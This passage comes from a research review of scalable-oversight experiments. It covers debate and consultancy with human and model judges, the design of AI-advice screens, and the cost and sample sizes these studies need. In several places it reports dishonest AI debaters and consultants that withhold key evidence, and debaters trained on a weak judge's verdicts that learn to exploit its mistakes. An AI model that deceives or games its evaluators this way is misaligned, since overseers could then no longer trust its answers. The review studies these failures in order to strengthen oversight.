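A bonus had a similar but weaker effect. In a separate test, participants could earn double pay by rating at least six sentences with at least 80 per cent accuracy. The bonus did not significantly raise overall accuracy, and people still followed the assistant's wrong verdicts. Among participants offered the bonus, the quotations-only screen was no longer significantly better than no help (72.4 against 68.9 per cent). A screen that helps beginners may do nothing for experienced or highly motivated overseers, and researchers who test it only in a first session would miss this.

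### Research that strengthened wrong answers

Quotations help only if people use them to test the AI's answer instead of looking for support for it. Recchia and colleagues saw the habit of looking for support among their freelancers, who could search the whole web.

Each freelancer worked through 48 questions, each with two possible answers. They first moved a slider to show how likely they thought each answer was. They then read a long answer in which GPT-4 explained its choice, moved the slider again, researched the question online and moved the slider a last time. Half of the freelancers also had GPT-4's list of research questions for checking its answer, ranked by priority.

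Research made both groups more confident in GPT-4's answers, including the wrong ones. The list of questions did not make people more accurate. People with the list moved less towards GPT-4's answer than the others did when it was right, but just as much when it was wrong.

Recchia and colleagues suggest that people may have gained confidence whenever they found support for any of GPT-4's claims, whether or not the claim bore on the choice. In one question, people had to choose the better of two Lojban translations of "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry." The translations differed only in one word, *klaku* or *krixa*. GPT-4 explained the whole sentence, including the opening words, which it said meant "At the funeral, I". One of the research questions it suggested was whether this was correct.

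Checking that claim could not help, because both options began with the same words. In Bayes' rule, the odds of option A against option B after seeing evidence E are

(odds before) × P(E | A) / P(E | B).

Evidence that is equally likely whichever option is right has a likelihood ratio of one and should not change the odds. A person who confirms the opening words has learned that GPT-4 knows some Lojban, but nothing about whether *klaku* means "cry", and can still easily feel that the answer has checked out. Experts thought that only about 40 per cent of the suggested questions, and half of those marked high priority, were likely to lead a non-expert's research in a useful direction.

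Showing the answer may also have made people's accuracy more alike. The standard deviation was four points among people who saw GPT-4's answer without the list and 12 points among the ten who worked without AI, though the two groups' averages were almost the same. Two of those ten beat everyone in the main study, and two others were right only 50 and 58 per cent of the time. If an answer on the screen moves everybody's accuracy towards the model's own 75 per cent, it helps the weakest overseers and hurts the strongest. The group without AI is too small to establish this, and the researchers did not assign people to it at random.

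Everyone in the main study read GPT-4's answer before doing research, so we can't tell whether seeing it early caused the misplaced confidence or whether the same web pages would have misled people anyway.

### Showing objections as well as answers

Researchers can show evaluators objections next to the answer instead of leaving them to look for weak points. The idea of having models write these objections goes back at least to 2022, when Saunders, Yeh and colleagues published *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*. McAleese and colleagues tested CriticGPT, which wrote critiques of code, with programmers.

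Besides a critique of one answer, a screen can show the arguments for and against several answers without recommending any. In *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance*, Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues (2026) compared this layout with a single recommendation for people reporting illegal posts on social media. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires platforms to let people report such posts. People who report a post must say why it is illegal, and most of them don't know the law.

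The 450 participants, all Prolific members in Germany, went through a simulated feed with ten harmless posts and two illegal ones. They had to choose the legal provision that each illegal post violated. A third worked without AI. Another third saw one suggested provision with a short rationale. The rest saw arguments for and against a range of provisions, with none selected in advance.

Each person with AI help received correct advice on one illegal post and wrong advice on the other. The team balanced the order across participants and randomly varied whether the wrong provision was a near miss, too broad or irrelevant.

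An AI system's natural mistakes tend to occur on questions that are also hard for people, so studies that rely on them can confuse the effect of wrong advice with the effect of a hard question. In the study by Jain and colleagues, unaided participants were right on 71.3 per cent of the sentences the assistant got right and 61.5 per cent of those it got wrong. Researchers can separate the two effects by planting errors where they choose, but planted errors may be easier or harder to spot than the ones a real system makes.

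When the advice was wrong, 74 per cent of people who saw arguments for and against chose the right provision, compared with 46 per cent of those who saw a single suggestion. When the advice was right, 82.0 per cent of those who saw the arguments chose correctly, compared with 86.7 per cent of those who saw a single suggestion. That difference was not statistically significant, but the study was too small to show that the two screens were equally good. People who saw the arguments also took longer when the advice was right, a median of 236 seconds against 204.

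As with the fact-checking assistant, which screen is better depends on how often the AI is wrong. If the small difference under correct advice is real, showing a single suggestion gives higher overall accuracy when the AI is right more than about 86 per cent of the time.

The arguments' advantage also depended on the type of error. Sekwenz and colleagues report that the arguments multiplied the odds of a right choice by about 11, but that figure is for near misses. Their model implies a factor of about four for suggestions that were too broad and no advantage for irrelevant ones, which people usually rejected anyway. The overall percentages imply a factor of a little over three.

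Two features of the study may have made the arguments look better than they were. Provisions the team hadn't targeted often had thin or placeholder text. If the right provision was among the few with full arguments, participants could have narrowed their choice by the look of the page. The two illegal posts were also variants of the same legal case, so someone who received the correct advice first could have applied it to the second post. The team alternated the order, which spreads this effect evenly between the screens but doesn't remove it.

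Two coders rated participants' written explanations and found no reliable difference between any of the three groups, even though the groups differed in how well they chose. An overseer's written reasons may therefore be a poor guide to how well a screen protects against wrong advice.

The fact-checking study included something close to a one-turn debate, in which people saw two versions of the assistant's output arguing for opposite verdicts. They were right 64.9 per cent of the time, slightly but not significantly less often than people without help. They did not follow the assistant's mistakes, but they also gained nothing when it was right. This screen had twice as much text as the next longest one, and Jain and colleagues suspect that people may have ignored it. They also had not trained the model to argue for both sides. In the first experiment by Recchia and colleagues, people who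 read opposing arguments did better on the chatbot's mistakes. Together, these results suggest that people are less likely to follow wrong advice when they see opposing arguments than when they see a bare recommendation. It is much less clear whether opposing arguments make people more accurate than no help does.

### The parts of a debate screen

In a debate study by Khan and colleagues, software compared every quotation in the transcript with the story being debated. It marked exact matches as verified and all other quotations as unverified, and the instructions told judges to trust only verified quotations. Without these marks, a judge without the story would have no way to know whether a dishonest debater had invented a passage. Of the 16 judges who answered a survey, 13 said they relied mostly on quotations to make up their minds.

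The team tested quotations on model judges, which were least accurate with arguments alone and most accurate with quotations alone. The researchers showed human judges both because they considered that more natural to read. But the mark on a quotation shows only that the words are in the story, and a debater can still leave out the lines that matter. When judges in consultancies chose the wrong answer, the most common reason (74 per cent of cases) was that they had failed to get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant.

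Word limits keep a comparison between debate and consultancy fair. Each debater could write 150 words a round and each consultant 300, so a three-round transcript of either kind had at most 900 words. Without equal limits, debate might have won simply because judges had more to read.

Khan and colleagues also randomised the position of the answers, in case judges favoured whichever came first. People showed little of this bias when they had a transcript, but more when they saw only the question and its two answers. Randomising also prevents a problem in Liu and colleagues' study, where the truthful side always spoke first in the same two stories.

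Judges reported their confidence on a scale from 5 to 95 per cent. This cap makes a logarithmic scoring rule usable, but it also affects measured calibration. A judge who always chooses 95 per cent and is always right will appear underconfident by five points, even though the scale goes no higher. The cap may explain a little of the underconfidence the team found in debates.

Written explanations help researchers find out why a verdict was wrong. The team read them alongside the transcripts for all 161 wrong verdicts in the main test. In 3 to 4 per cent of cases, the explanation showed that the judge had meant to choose the other answer. Among the wrong debate verdicts, the judge had misread the debate or missed key evidence in 25 per cent, and the honest debater had chosen poor quotations in 67 per cent. A verdict could have several causes. With accuracy scores alone, the team would have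 attributed all of these errors to the judge or the method.

When judges can ask questions between rounds, the transcript is more likely to address what they need to know. But each judge then reads a different transcript, which makes the comparison noisier. For consultancies without a live judge, the team had GPT-4 Turbo ask the questions, and people read the finished exchange. In the training results, questions from the judge did not make debates more accurate. Some screens, including the one Liu and colleagues used, also hold back each speech until a countdown ends.

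### Asking for an opinion before showing the AI's

Jain and colleagues cite a 2021 paper by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos as evidence that requiring people to decide before they see AI advice can reduce over-reliance. A person who has already thought about the question can compare the advice with their own thinking.

A first opinion also shows what the judge already knew, so researchers can use it to measure reliance with two rates. The first is how often people who start out wrong switch when the AI is right, and the second is how often people who start out right keep their answer when the AI is wrong. A good screen raises both rates, while one that only makes people trust the AI more raises the first and lowers the second.

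But asking judges for a first opinion also changes them, because they may then defend that opinion against good advice. On questions far beyond the judge's knowledge, the first opinion is little more than a guess, as it was in the first experiment by Recchia and colleagues. In both of their experiments, the team asked every participant for a first estimate, so the results don't show what difference asking made.

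Overseers may also know the AI's answer before they give their own. Recchia and colleagues give the example of a person deciding whether a powerful model is truthful when it claims to be aligned. The evaluator knows or can guess the model's claim, so hiding it on the screen would make no difference. Experiments that withhold the AI's answer until the judge has decided will not show how well people judge in that position.

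### Testing the elements separately

Most of these studies compare whole screens that differ in several ways at once. To find out which elements matter, researchers could switch each one on or off at random. Three elements (the AI's verdict, its quotations and a request for a first opinion) give eight versions of the screen, and each participant would see one. Researchers would plant the AI's errors at random and report participants' accuracy separately for right and wrong advice.

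This design needs fewer judgments because each one counts towards all three comparisons. Suppose an element lowers accuracy on planted errors from 60 to 50 per cent. Detecting that drop with 80 per cent probability takes about 770 independent judgments of wrong advice, half with the element and half without it. The same 770 would cover all three elements, whereas three separate experiments would need about 2,300. If a quarter of the advice is wrong, participants would have to make about 3,100 judgments in total.

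In the fact-checking study, a verdict did significant harm only when something else accompanied it, so researchers would want to know whether quotations change the effect of a verdict. Testing such a combination would again take about four times as many judgments as testing one element.

A simpler experiment would test whether seeing the AI's answer early caused the freelancers' misplaced confidence. Researchers would randomly assign people to read the answer either before or after doing their own research. If those who read it afterwards were less confident in its wrong answers, delaying the answer would be a simple remedy wherever overseers don't already know what the AI has claimed. Researchers should repeat both experiments with people who have practised the task, since the best screen in the fact-checking study stopped helping once participants had more experience.

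## Cost per judgment and sample size

Many experiments that would settle open questions about judges, pay, training and screens need hundreds or thousands of judgments. Whether anyone runs them depends largely on how much each judgment costs and how much information it adds.

### What one usable judgment costs

The cost of a usable judgment is

C = [(1 + f)(wt/60 + b) + H/m] / r,

where w is the hourly wage, t the minutes per judgment, b the average bonus and f the platform's fee as a fraction of pay. H is what the team spends on screening and training for each judge it admits, m is the number of judgments each judge gives, and r is the share of judgments left after exclusions.

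Liu and colleagues collected one judgment per person and paid $4.50 for 15 minutes. Prolific's records list all 400 submissions as approved, so the team evidently paid the 31 people it later excluded. The $1,800 in base pay bought 369 usable judgments, at $4.88 each. About half the judges earned a 50-cent bonus, which raised the cost to about $5.16 per judgment. Assuming a platform fee of a third of pay, the cost would be about $6.90. The team had planned a $1 bonus but halved it for budget reasons, which saved only about $100.

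Little of that money paid for judging. A person reading at 250 words a minute would finish one of these debates in about three minutes. Instructions, the practice round and questionnaires took up much of the rest of the session.

A trained pool follows the opposite pattern, costing a lot at the start and little per judgment afterwards. Khan and colleagues paid $35 an hour and collected 6,476 judgments in over a thousand hours. Each judgment therefore took at least 9.3 minutes and cost at least $5.40, which is close to the panel's price even though the hourly wage was nearly twice as high. But 30 people judged 48 questions each during the two weeks of onboarding, which cost about $7,800 at the same pace. The 21 who stayed then spent one to two paid hours on calibration training, which cost about another $1,100. More than a quarter of this $8,900 went to the nine people the team dropped.

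Onboarding therefore cost about $423 for each judge who stayed. Spreading this cost over the 953 judgments in the main test adds $9.32 to each, for a total of $14.73 per judgment. Spreading it over all 4,314 judgments in the team's ten experiments adds only $2.06, for a total of $7.46. These figures leave out any fee to the recruiting company. They also average over procedures that differ in cost. Judges who questioned the debaters typically waited 30 to 60 seconds for each new round, and two waits cost between $0.58 and $1.17 in wages.

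The judges in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* fall between these cases. The belief survey used to select them cost $1,973, or $2.20 for each of the 896 sessions in the analysis. Sessions took about 11 minutes, which adds $3.30 at an assumed $18 an hour, for a total of $5.50 per session.

Experts cost far more, mainly because their work takes longer. METR paid software developers $150 an hour in its first trial and $50 in its second (published in 2026). At those rates, a 50-minute code review like those in McAleese and colleagues' study would cost $125 or $42. These are only estimates, because METR's developers were doing their own work, not reviewing an AI system's code. The lower rate may also attract a different kind of expert.

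### How many judgments a comparison needs

To compare two methods, with a different group of judges for each, researchers need about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

judgments per group, where p₁ and p₂ are the accuracies they expect. The 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5 per cent significance threshold, and the 0.84 to an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. For accuracies of 60 and 70 per cent, the formula gives 7.85 × (0.24 + 0.21) / 0.01, or about 353.

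Halving the difference in accuracy that a study needs to detect roughly quadruples the sample. Telling 60 from 65 per cent takes about 1,470 judgments per group, while telling 60 from 80 per cent takes about 80. Judgments also vary less when accuracy is close to 100 per cent, which reduces the sample needed, so telling 80 from 90 per cent takes about 196 per group.

The table shows the cost of 706 judgments, the number needed to tell 60 per cent from 70 per cent if every judgment were independent. It leaves out bonuses and fees, except for the fees in the belief survey.

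| Judges | Fixed cost | Cost per further judgment | Cost of 706 judgments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online panel, one judgment each | none | $4.88 | $3,400 |
| Panel selected by survey | $1,973 | $3.30 | $4,300 |
| Trained pool | $8,900 | $5.40 | $12,700 |
| Experts at $50 an hour | none | $42 | $29,400 |
| Experts at $150 an hour | none | $125 | $88,300 |

### Repeated judgments from the same people

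Judgments from the same person aren't independent, because a good judge tends to be right on all of them and a poor judge wrong. Researchers correct for this by dividing the number of judgments by the design effect,

D = 1 + (m − 1)ρ.

The intraclass correlation, ρ, is the share of the variation in right and wrong verdicts that comes from differences between judges. If ρ is zero, each judgment counts as an independent observation, while if it is one, a judge's second verdict adds no information to the first.

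The 953 judgments in the main test by Khan and colleagues came from 21 people, or about 45 each. If ρ is 0.05, the design effect is about 3.2, so the judgments carry about as much information about judges' accuracy as 296 independent ones. The 0.05 is an assumption and may be high. The spread in ability that Michael and colleagues estimated for their judges implies a ρ of about 0.024, which would make the 953 judgments equivalent to about 460 independent ones.

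The next table shows what each group needs to tell 60 from 70 per cent when ρ is 0.05 and each judge uses only one method.

| Judgments per person | Design effect | Judgments per group | People per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 353 | 353 |
| 5 | 1.20 | 424 | 85 |
| 20 | 1.95 | 689 | 35 |
| 45 | 3.20 | 1,130 | 26 |

As each judge answers more questions, the number of judges needed in each group falls towards 18 but never below it, so a study with ten judges in each group could not reach 80 per cent power for this difference however many questions they answered.

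### Many people once, or a few people often

Judging once is the most informative design per judgment, but usually not per dollar. If each person costs F to bring in and each judgment costs c, the cheapest number of judgments per person is

m* = √[(F/c) × (1 − ρ)/ρ].

Suppose a 15-minute panel session has ten minutes of instructions and questionnaires and five minutes of judging. Then F is $3, c is $1.50 and, with ρ at 0.05, the best number of debates per person is about six. Having 74 people judge six debates each would cost about $890 and give as much information as having 353 people judge one each, which would cost about $1,590.

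Asking each person for only one judgment therefore adds about $1,400 to the cost of a two-group study, but it keeps one debate from influencing the next. The extra cost is reasonable when a debate can change beliefs that bear on later questions, as in the experiment by Carro and colleagues. If the questions are unrelated, the money would be better spent on a larger sample.

For the trained pool, F is $423 and c is $5.40, so the cheapest design has about 39 judgments per person. Judges in the main test made about 45 each, which is close to that, although the team also used the same people in its other experiments.

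The design effect matters less when each judge uses every method, as Khan's judges did, because most of the difference in ability between judges then cancels out. If debate helps every judge by about the same amount, the 953 judgments count almost in full towards estimating the gap between methods. But the benefit may differ between judges, whose accuracy varied more in consultancy than in debate, mainly because dishonest consultants fooled some of them much more often than others. Part of that spread is chance, since each judge saw only about a dozen dishonest consultants, and 21 people are too few to show how debate's advantage varies across a population.

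A small group of people who each make many judgments is an economical way to compare methods, but it gives a poor estimate of how accurate people in general are. Researchers also can't use each judge in every condition when a condition has lasting effects. Trained judges can't become untrained again, for example, so researchers must increase the sample size of a training trial by the full design effect.

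### Questions cluster too

Judgments about the same question are also correlated, because some questions are harder than others. In an extreme case, accuracy on the four stories used by Liu and colleagues ranged from 29 to 72 per cent among the judges who explained their verdicts. After allowing for chance, differences between stories account for about 13 per cent of the variation in verdicts.

With about 92 judgments per story, the design effect is nearly 13, so the 369 judgments are equivalent to about 29 independent ones for estimating how often people can solve detective stories from a debate. Recruiting ten thousand people would raise that number to only about 31, because the study would still have four stories.

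Having only four stories is less of a problem for the finding about manipulative rhetoric, because each side of every story used the manipulative style equally often, which largely cancels the effect of the story's difficulty. But they are too few to show whether rhetoric works equally well on other kinds of case.

Quirks in a transcript can also affect every judge who reads it. Liu's team planned for five people to judge each manipulated debate and 20 to judge each plain one, so one unusually weak speech could affect several verdicts. Khan's team generated a new transcript for every judge, even when two judges had the same question and procedure. Model calls are cheap compared with wages, so most teams that use AI debaters can do the same, unless they need to check the wording of each speech or keep it fixed.

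### Comparisons that were too small

The main comparison by Liu and colleagues had just enough judges to detect the 8.6-point shift they found. Their tests of the four separate styles had about 74 judges each and needed about 250. Testing all four at that size would have taken about a thousand judges and cost about $4,900 before bonuses and fees. Even a thousand may be too few, because an effect estimated from a study that could only just detect it tends to be too large. If the true shift is six points, the number of judges needed doubles.

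The sceptical judges in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* completed 216 debate sessions and 221 consultancy sessions. That is enough to reliably detect a gap of about 13 points, but the observed gap was 4.7 points, and the chance of detecting a true gap of that size was less than one in five. Detecting it reliably would take nearly 1,600 sessions of each kind, and more after accounting for repeated judgments from the same people. The paper gives p = 0.2 for this gap in its text and p < 0.01 in a caption, but the counts are compatible only with a non-significant result. Because the sample was small, that result doesn't show that debate is no better than consultancy at helping sceptics. The comparison across all judges, with 448 sessions of each kind, was large enough to detect the ten-point gap it found.

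Carro and colleagues had so few judges per method that they could reliably detect only gaps of about 21 points or more between the final scores for debate and consultancy.

A study can be large enough to answer one of its questions and too small to answer another. Khan and colleagues had about 240 judgments for each of their four procedures, which was just enough to detect a ten-point lead for debate over consultancy. Their conclusion that letting the judge ask questions doesn't help is less secure. The comparison between the two kinds of debate was likely to detect a gain of about eight points, but could easily have missed a gain of five.

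### Whether to buy more people, more questions or more training

When J judges give N judgments on Q questions, spread evenly, the variance of the estimated accuracy p is roughly

p(1 − p) × [ρ_J/J + ρ_Q/Q + (1 − ρ_J − ρ_Q)/N],

where ρ_J and ρ_Q are the shares of variation due to judges and to questions. The largest of the three terms in the brackets shows what the study is short of.

In Liu and colleagues' study, the four stories account for about 93 per cent of the variance in overall accuracy, so extra money would be best spent on more stories. In Khan and colleagues' study, if both shares are 0.05, the 21 judges account for 54 per cent of the variance, the 47 questions for 24 per cent and the individual judgments for 22 per cent. Recruiting new judges would therefore help most. Asking the same judges the same number of questions from a longer list would help less, and collecting repeated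 verdicts on the old questions would help least.

A question can cost more than a judgment, because someone has to establish the right answer. At an assumed $35 an hour, the three checks that Worledge and colleagues required for each court file would cost about $25 a case. If a judgment costs $5 and questions account for 13 per cent of the variation, the cheapest design under the same square-root rule has about six judgments per question. Khan and colleagues collected about 20 judgments per question, and Liu and colleagues collected about 92 per story.

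Spending less on each official answer would cost more overall, because wrong answers increase the number of judgments a study needs. Before the third check, two assistants agreed on 88 to 100 per cent of cases, depending on the legal requirement. If 5 per cent of the official answers to two-choice questions are wrong, a true difference between 60 and 70 per cent accuracy appears as one between 59 and 68 per cent, and detecting it takes about a quarter more judgments.

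Training is an expensive way to gain precision. If it raised accuracy under both methods by 20 points, from 60 and 70 per cent to 80 and 90, the study would need 392 judgments instead of 706. At the prices above, that would save about $1,300, enough to onboard three judges. Training is worth the money if researchers want to know how trained overseers perform or will use the same pool of judges for several experiments. It could also be worth the money if it widened the gap between the methods, because doubling the gap cuts the sample to about a quarter.

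A developer who wants correct verdicts, rather than an estimate of how often judges are right, can spend the money on several verdicts per question. When Khan and colleagues pooled several judges' verdicts on each question and weighted them by confidence, accuracy in debates rose from 88 per cent to between 95 and 98 per cent. The judges had read different debates on the same question, so the team could not tell whether pooling helped by cancelling out the judges' mistakes or by making up for debates in which the honest side had argued badly. Six verdicts from trained judges cost about $32 in wages, less than one expert code review at $50 an hour, but the tasks are too different to show that the pool could replace the expert.

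## Language models as substitutes for human judges

Most of the cost of a human judgment is the judge's time. If a language model could do the judging, researchers would seldom have to settle for a study that is too small. But a model judge helps predict human oversight only if it responds to debate and consultancy roughly as people do.

### Experiments without people

Khan and colleagues tested both human and model judges in a study published earlier in 2024. In July of that year, Kenton and colleagues published a study that used only model judges and covered far more kinds of question. The debaters were copies of Google's Gemini Pro 1.5, and the judges were that model and three weaker ones. In three of the nine question sets, the answer was in an article that the judge couldn't see. In the other six, the judge saw everything the debaters saw, and the gap between them was in ability at subjects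 such as mathematics, coding and logic.

Kenton and colleagues found that judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy on every kind of task. They call consultancy a weak baseline because the adviser argues for the wrong answer half the time. They also compared debate with a judge answering alone, which is a harder test. On tasks where the article was hidden from the judge, debate beat answering alone without the article but not answering alone with it. On the other tasks, debate helped little or not at all compared with answering alone.

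The adviser could also choose which answer to defend. Judges were then just as convinced by advisers who chose the wrong answer as by those who chose the right one, so training on the judges' verdicts would have rewarded mistakes. When a second model argued against the chosen answer, judges rejected wrong choices much more often and accepted right ones a little less often.

People may do slightly better than these judges when they question a single adviser. In the chatbot experiment by Recchia and colleagues, participants ended up agreeing with the chatbot on about 82 per cent of the questions it answered correctly and 62 per cent of those it got wrong. However, half of the participants had also read an argument for the other answer, and the questions were different from those the models judged, so the gap may have little to do with whether the judge is a person or a model.

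Later researchers have used model verdicts to train debaters as well as to test them. Carro and colleagues describe a 2026 experiment in which a weaker model judged debates about mathematics. Training made the answers more accurate, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge's mistakes. A human judge might not make the same mistakes, so the experiment may not reveal whether or how debaters trained this way would mislead people.

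### People and models on the same ten subjects

Carro and colleagues ran the comparison with human judges that Kenton's team had asked for. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides, and the judges were people or weaker models. The human judges first chose between two general statements, such as that scientists have or have not captured an image of a black hole. They then chose between two more specific statements and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. After reading three rounds of debate or questioning a consultant, most of them answered the specific question again.

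The team recruited about 690 people and kept 507. It excluded people who failed an attention check or finished very quickly, and removed others at random to balance the numbers who began with true and false general beliefs. The published percentages imply 493 people in the five experiments. Of these, 80 questioned a consultant, 92 judged a debate, 89 read a debate and then answered a different question on the same subject, 127 discussed a debate in small groups, and 105 discussed one with two language models.

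Among the 92 people who judged alone, 19 changed from the wrong answer to the right one and four changed from right to wrong, which raised accuracy by 16 points. Consultancy changed more minds without improving accuracy. Sixteen people switched to the right answer and 18 to the wrong one, while average confidence rose from 57 to 73.

The measured gain from debate is probably too large, because the debate group's low starting score was partly bad luck. The other four groups started between 50 and 52 per cent, and some of the debate group's guessers might have improved just by guessing again. The debate group's final score is also not significantly better than a coin toss for a group of that size.

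Including the people in the two discussion experiments gives a better estimate, because they too answered before and after reading a debate, and did so before talking to anyone. Together with the 92, they make 324 judges, whose accuracy rose from 48.5 to 58.6 per cent. Debate therefore did help people, by about ten points (95 per cent interval about 5 to 16). Accuracy improved about 13 points more with debate than with consultancy, with an interval from about −3 to 28. The team also paid an average of £16.93 an hour for debate and £11.48 for consultancy, which may have attracted different people.

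The table compares people with models that received no instructions about what to believe. The last column shows how the number of wrong answers changed after the debate.

| Judge | Right before debate (%) | Right after debate (%) | Change in wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| People judging alone (92) | 41.3 | 57.6 | −28% |
| All people who read a debate (324) | 48.5 | 58.6 | −20% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9 | 96.0 | −43% |
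| GPT-5.2 | 84.8 | 90.4 | −37% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8 | 91.3 | +6% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4 | 84.8 | +11% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3 | 78.9 | +43% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 68.2 | 58.6 | +30% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74.4 | 62.8 | +45% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3 | 47.5 | +90% |

Among the models, only GPT-5.2's gain (p = .044) and Gemma's loss (p < .01) were statistically significant; Claude Sonnet 4's loss was not (p = .068). GPT-5.2 removed a larger share of its errors than people did, although the paper's title claims that people correct their judgments through debate and weaker models do not. GPT-5.2 gained fewer points than people because it had fewer errors to remove. The models' starting scores make it hard to conclude more, since debate only had to prompt them to recall facts that were probably in their training data.

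Models given true or false beliefs in their instructions had an average accuracy near 50 per cent before debate, as people did, but the resemblance is superficial. Claude Sonnet 4 was right 91 per cent of the time when given the true belief and 13 per cent when given the false one. The figures for the 92 people were 62 and 20 per cent. Among judges with false beliefs, debate raised people's accuracy from 20 to 44 per cent and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 4 to 20, but lowered Claude's from 13 to 8. Writing a false belief into a prompt evidently doesn't reproduce the way a person holds one, and the effect of debate depends heavily on the model.

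### Panels of judges

People made better judges in panels. Carro and colleagues sorted 216 of their participants into 72 artificial groups of three who had read the same debate. With votes weighted by confidence, panel accuracy rose from 45.8 per cent before the debate to 65.3 per cent after it (p = .028). With simple majority voting, it rose from 43.1 to 62.5 per cent. The results under the two rules differ by only two panels, so the study gives little reason to prefer either.

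Most of the 19-point rise comes from the debates rather than the voting. If each of three judges is right with probability p, and their mistakes are independent, the majority is right with probability

3p² − 2p³.

The formula gives 62.8 per cent for individuals who are right 58.6 per cent of the time, as the 324 were after their debates. This is almost exactly what the majority panels achieved, so voting added about four points to what one person would have scored. The formula also lowers scores that are below one half, so panels of people who begin slightly worse than chance start lower than their members and appear to gain more.

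Conversation did not clearly improve accuracy. The 127 people who discussed a debate for three to ten minutes, with a researcher moderating, went from 63.0 to 62.2 per cent accuracy, while their confidence rose from 66 to 71. People who discussed it with two language models improved from 54.3 to 57.1 per cent, which could easily be chance.

Panels of identical models gained less from voting than people did. Voting raised the accuracy of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, some of which had been told the truth and others a falsehood, from 50.5 to 53.8 per cent, and seven copies did no better. When the copies had to reach agreement through discussion, accuracy fell from 49.0 to 44.0 per cent (p = .022), because copies in the minority tended to adopt the majority's answer whether or not it was right. Discussion raised accuracy from 58.3 to 64.3 per cent in panels of seven that mixed different models,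 but the team had also given those judges different demographic profiles, so it can't tell whether the mixture of models caused the improvement.

These results fit an argument that Carro and colleagues take from a 2026 paper by Voudouris, Witte and Akata. A dishonest debater can learn to exploit judges' systematic mistakes. A jury whose members make different mistakes offers some protection, but adding jurors with the same bias does not. Khan and colleagues found that pooling repeated verdicts from GPT-4-Turbo reduced its errors in debates by 19 per cent, with no further gain beyond three votes. Pooling people's verdicts, which came from different debates, removed more than half of their errors.

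### Confidence, answer order and persuasion

In the experiments by Khan and colleagues, both model and human judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy. Model judges were right in 76 per cent of debates and 54 per cent of consultancies, a difference of 22 percentage points. For human judges, the difference was 10 points. A team that used only model judges would have correctly chosen debate but overestimated its advantage for human judges by a factor of about two.

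The team also had GPT-4-Turbo judge the transcripts that people had read, and compared its confidence with theirs. The model was overconfident under every procedure, while people were underconfident in debates. A developer who kept only confident verdicts would therefore discard some good judgments from people and accept some bad ones from the model. Carro and colleagues found a similar contrast. Among people who had judged a debate, accuracy was 61 per cent overall and 75 per cent among those at least 85 per cent confident. Claude's confidence mostly reflected whether its answer matched the belief in its instructions, so when that belief was false, it was less confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones.

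Answer order affects weak models much more than strong ones. In Khan's experiments, swapping the two answers changed GPT-3.5-Turbo's accuracy most, while GPT-4-Turbo was about as sensitive to order as people were. Carro's small models were worse. Llama was right 83 per cent of the time when the argument for the true statement came first and 42 per cent when it came second, so order alone must have decided at least 41 per cent of the debates. Both teams showed every debate in both orders, which stops this from favouring one side, but a verdict that depends on order still isn't a judgment about the arguments. Claude Sonnet 4 showed no significant effect of order.

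Human and model judges may share some weaknesses. GPT-4-Turbo favoured debaters who wrote longer arguments, and Liu and colleagues found hints of the same bias in people.

Models and people may still be persuaded by different things. Khan's team used Elo ratings, the system from chess, to score debaters by how often they persuaded model judges. Claude 2.1 scored 79 and GPT-3.5-Turbo −60, which implies that Claude would win about 69 per cent of debates between them. More persuasive debaters had led model judges to more accurate verdicts, so if people responded as model judges do, they should have judged Claude's debates more accurately than GPT-3.5's. They were about equally accurate on both. The team concluded that people and models differ in what persuades them, but the evidence is thin, with 519 verdicts on 32 questions and only two weak debaters.

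### When a model judge benefits from debate

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) offers an explanation for the mixed results with model judges. In the study, one model solved a problem, a critic (a copy of the same model) said whether the solution was right and why, and a weaker model gave the verdict. The problems were 976 programming tasks and 120 visual logic puzzles, whose solutions a computer could check. The study compared this setup with a form of consultancy in which the model argued for its own solution without a critic.

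The team measured judges by macro-F1, which averages how well a judge identifies right answers and how well it identifies wrong ones, so a judge who accepts everything scores badly. The critic helped in three of five pairings of debater and judge and made no difference in the other two. The gains were 14 to 16 points with the main instructions, and 7 points in one pairing when the team simplified the instructions. Most of the improvement came from judges accepting fewer wrong solutions.

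In the three successful pairings, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judges checked what the critic told them. Elasky and colleagues read the judges' reasoning and counted how often a correct verdict rested on the judge's own working. The rate was at least 91 per cent in debates where the critic helped. In the two failed pairings, it fell from 61–82 per cent without a critic to 16–53 per cent with one, because judges summarised the critic's opinion instead of testing it. The critic's advantage and the judges' checking were both missing in these two pairings, so we can't tell which matters more, and five pairings are too few to establish a rule.

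The critic's opening statement produced nearly all the gain. Removing the later rebuttals left 94 to 99 per cent of verdicts unchanged in the successful pairings.

Language models are hard to substitute for human judges because the choice of judge model decided the result. A team using OpenAI's gpt-oss models would have concluded that a critic is useless, while a team using the larger Qwen models would have concluded that it is useful. Researchers could ask the same two questions of people by measuring whether the critic classifies answers better than the participants do and whether participants check its claims. The programmers who ran the code to test CriticGPT's complaints would probably pass the second test, but the freelancers who confirmed an irrelevant part of a Lojban translation would not.

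### Which work to give to models and which to people

Model judges suit early work, when a team tries many prompts, debaters and formats and expects to discard most of them. Khan and colleagues used model judges to choose promising debaters before paying people to judge them. The danger is that a team discards a format that helps human judges but not models. Someone who had tested debate on Carro's three small models would have given it up. A team can guard against this by including in its human experiment one or two formats that did poorly with model judges.

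Questions about pay, fatigue, screen layout and mistaken beliefs would still require human subjects, as would any claim about how accurate human overseers are. A developer who trains AI systems on a model's verdicts would test that model instead. The two sides disagree about whether a ranking of methods obtained from models alone counts as evidence about human oversight. Khan's experiments support ranking debate above consultancy but not the size of the difference, and Carro's results varied between models.

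### A paired experiment

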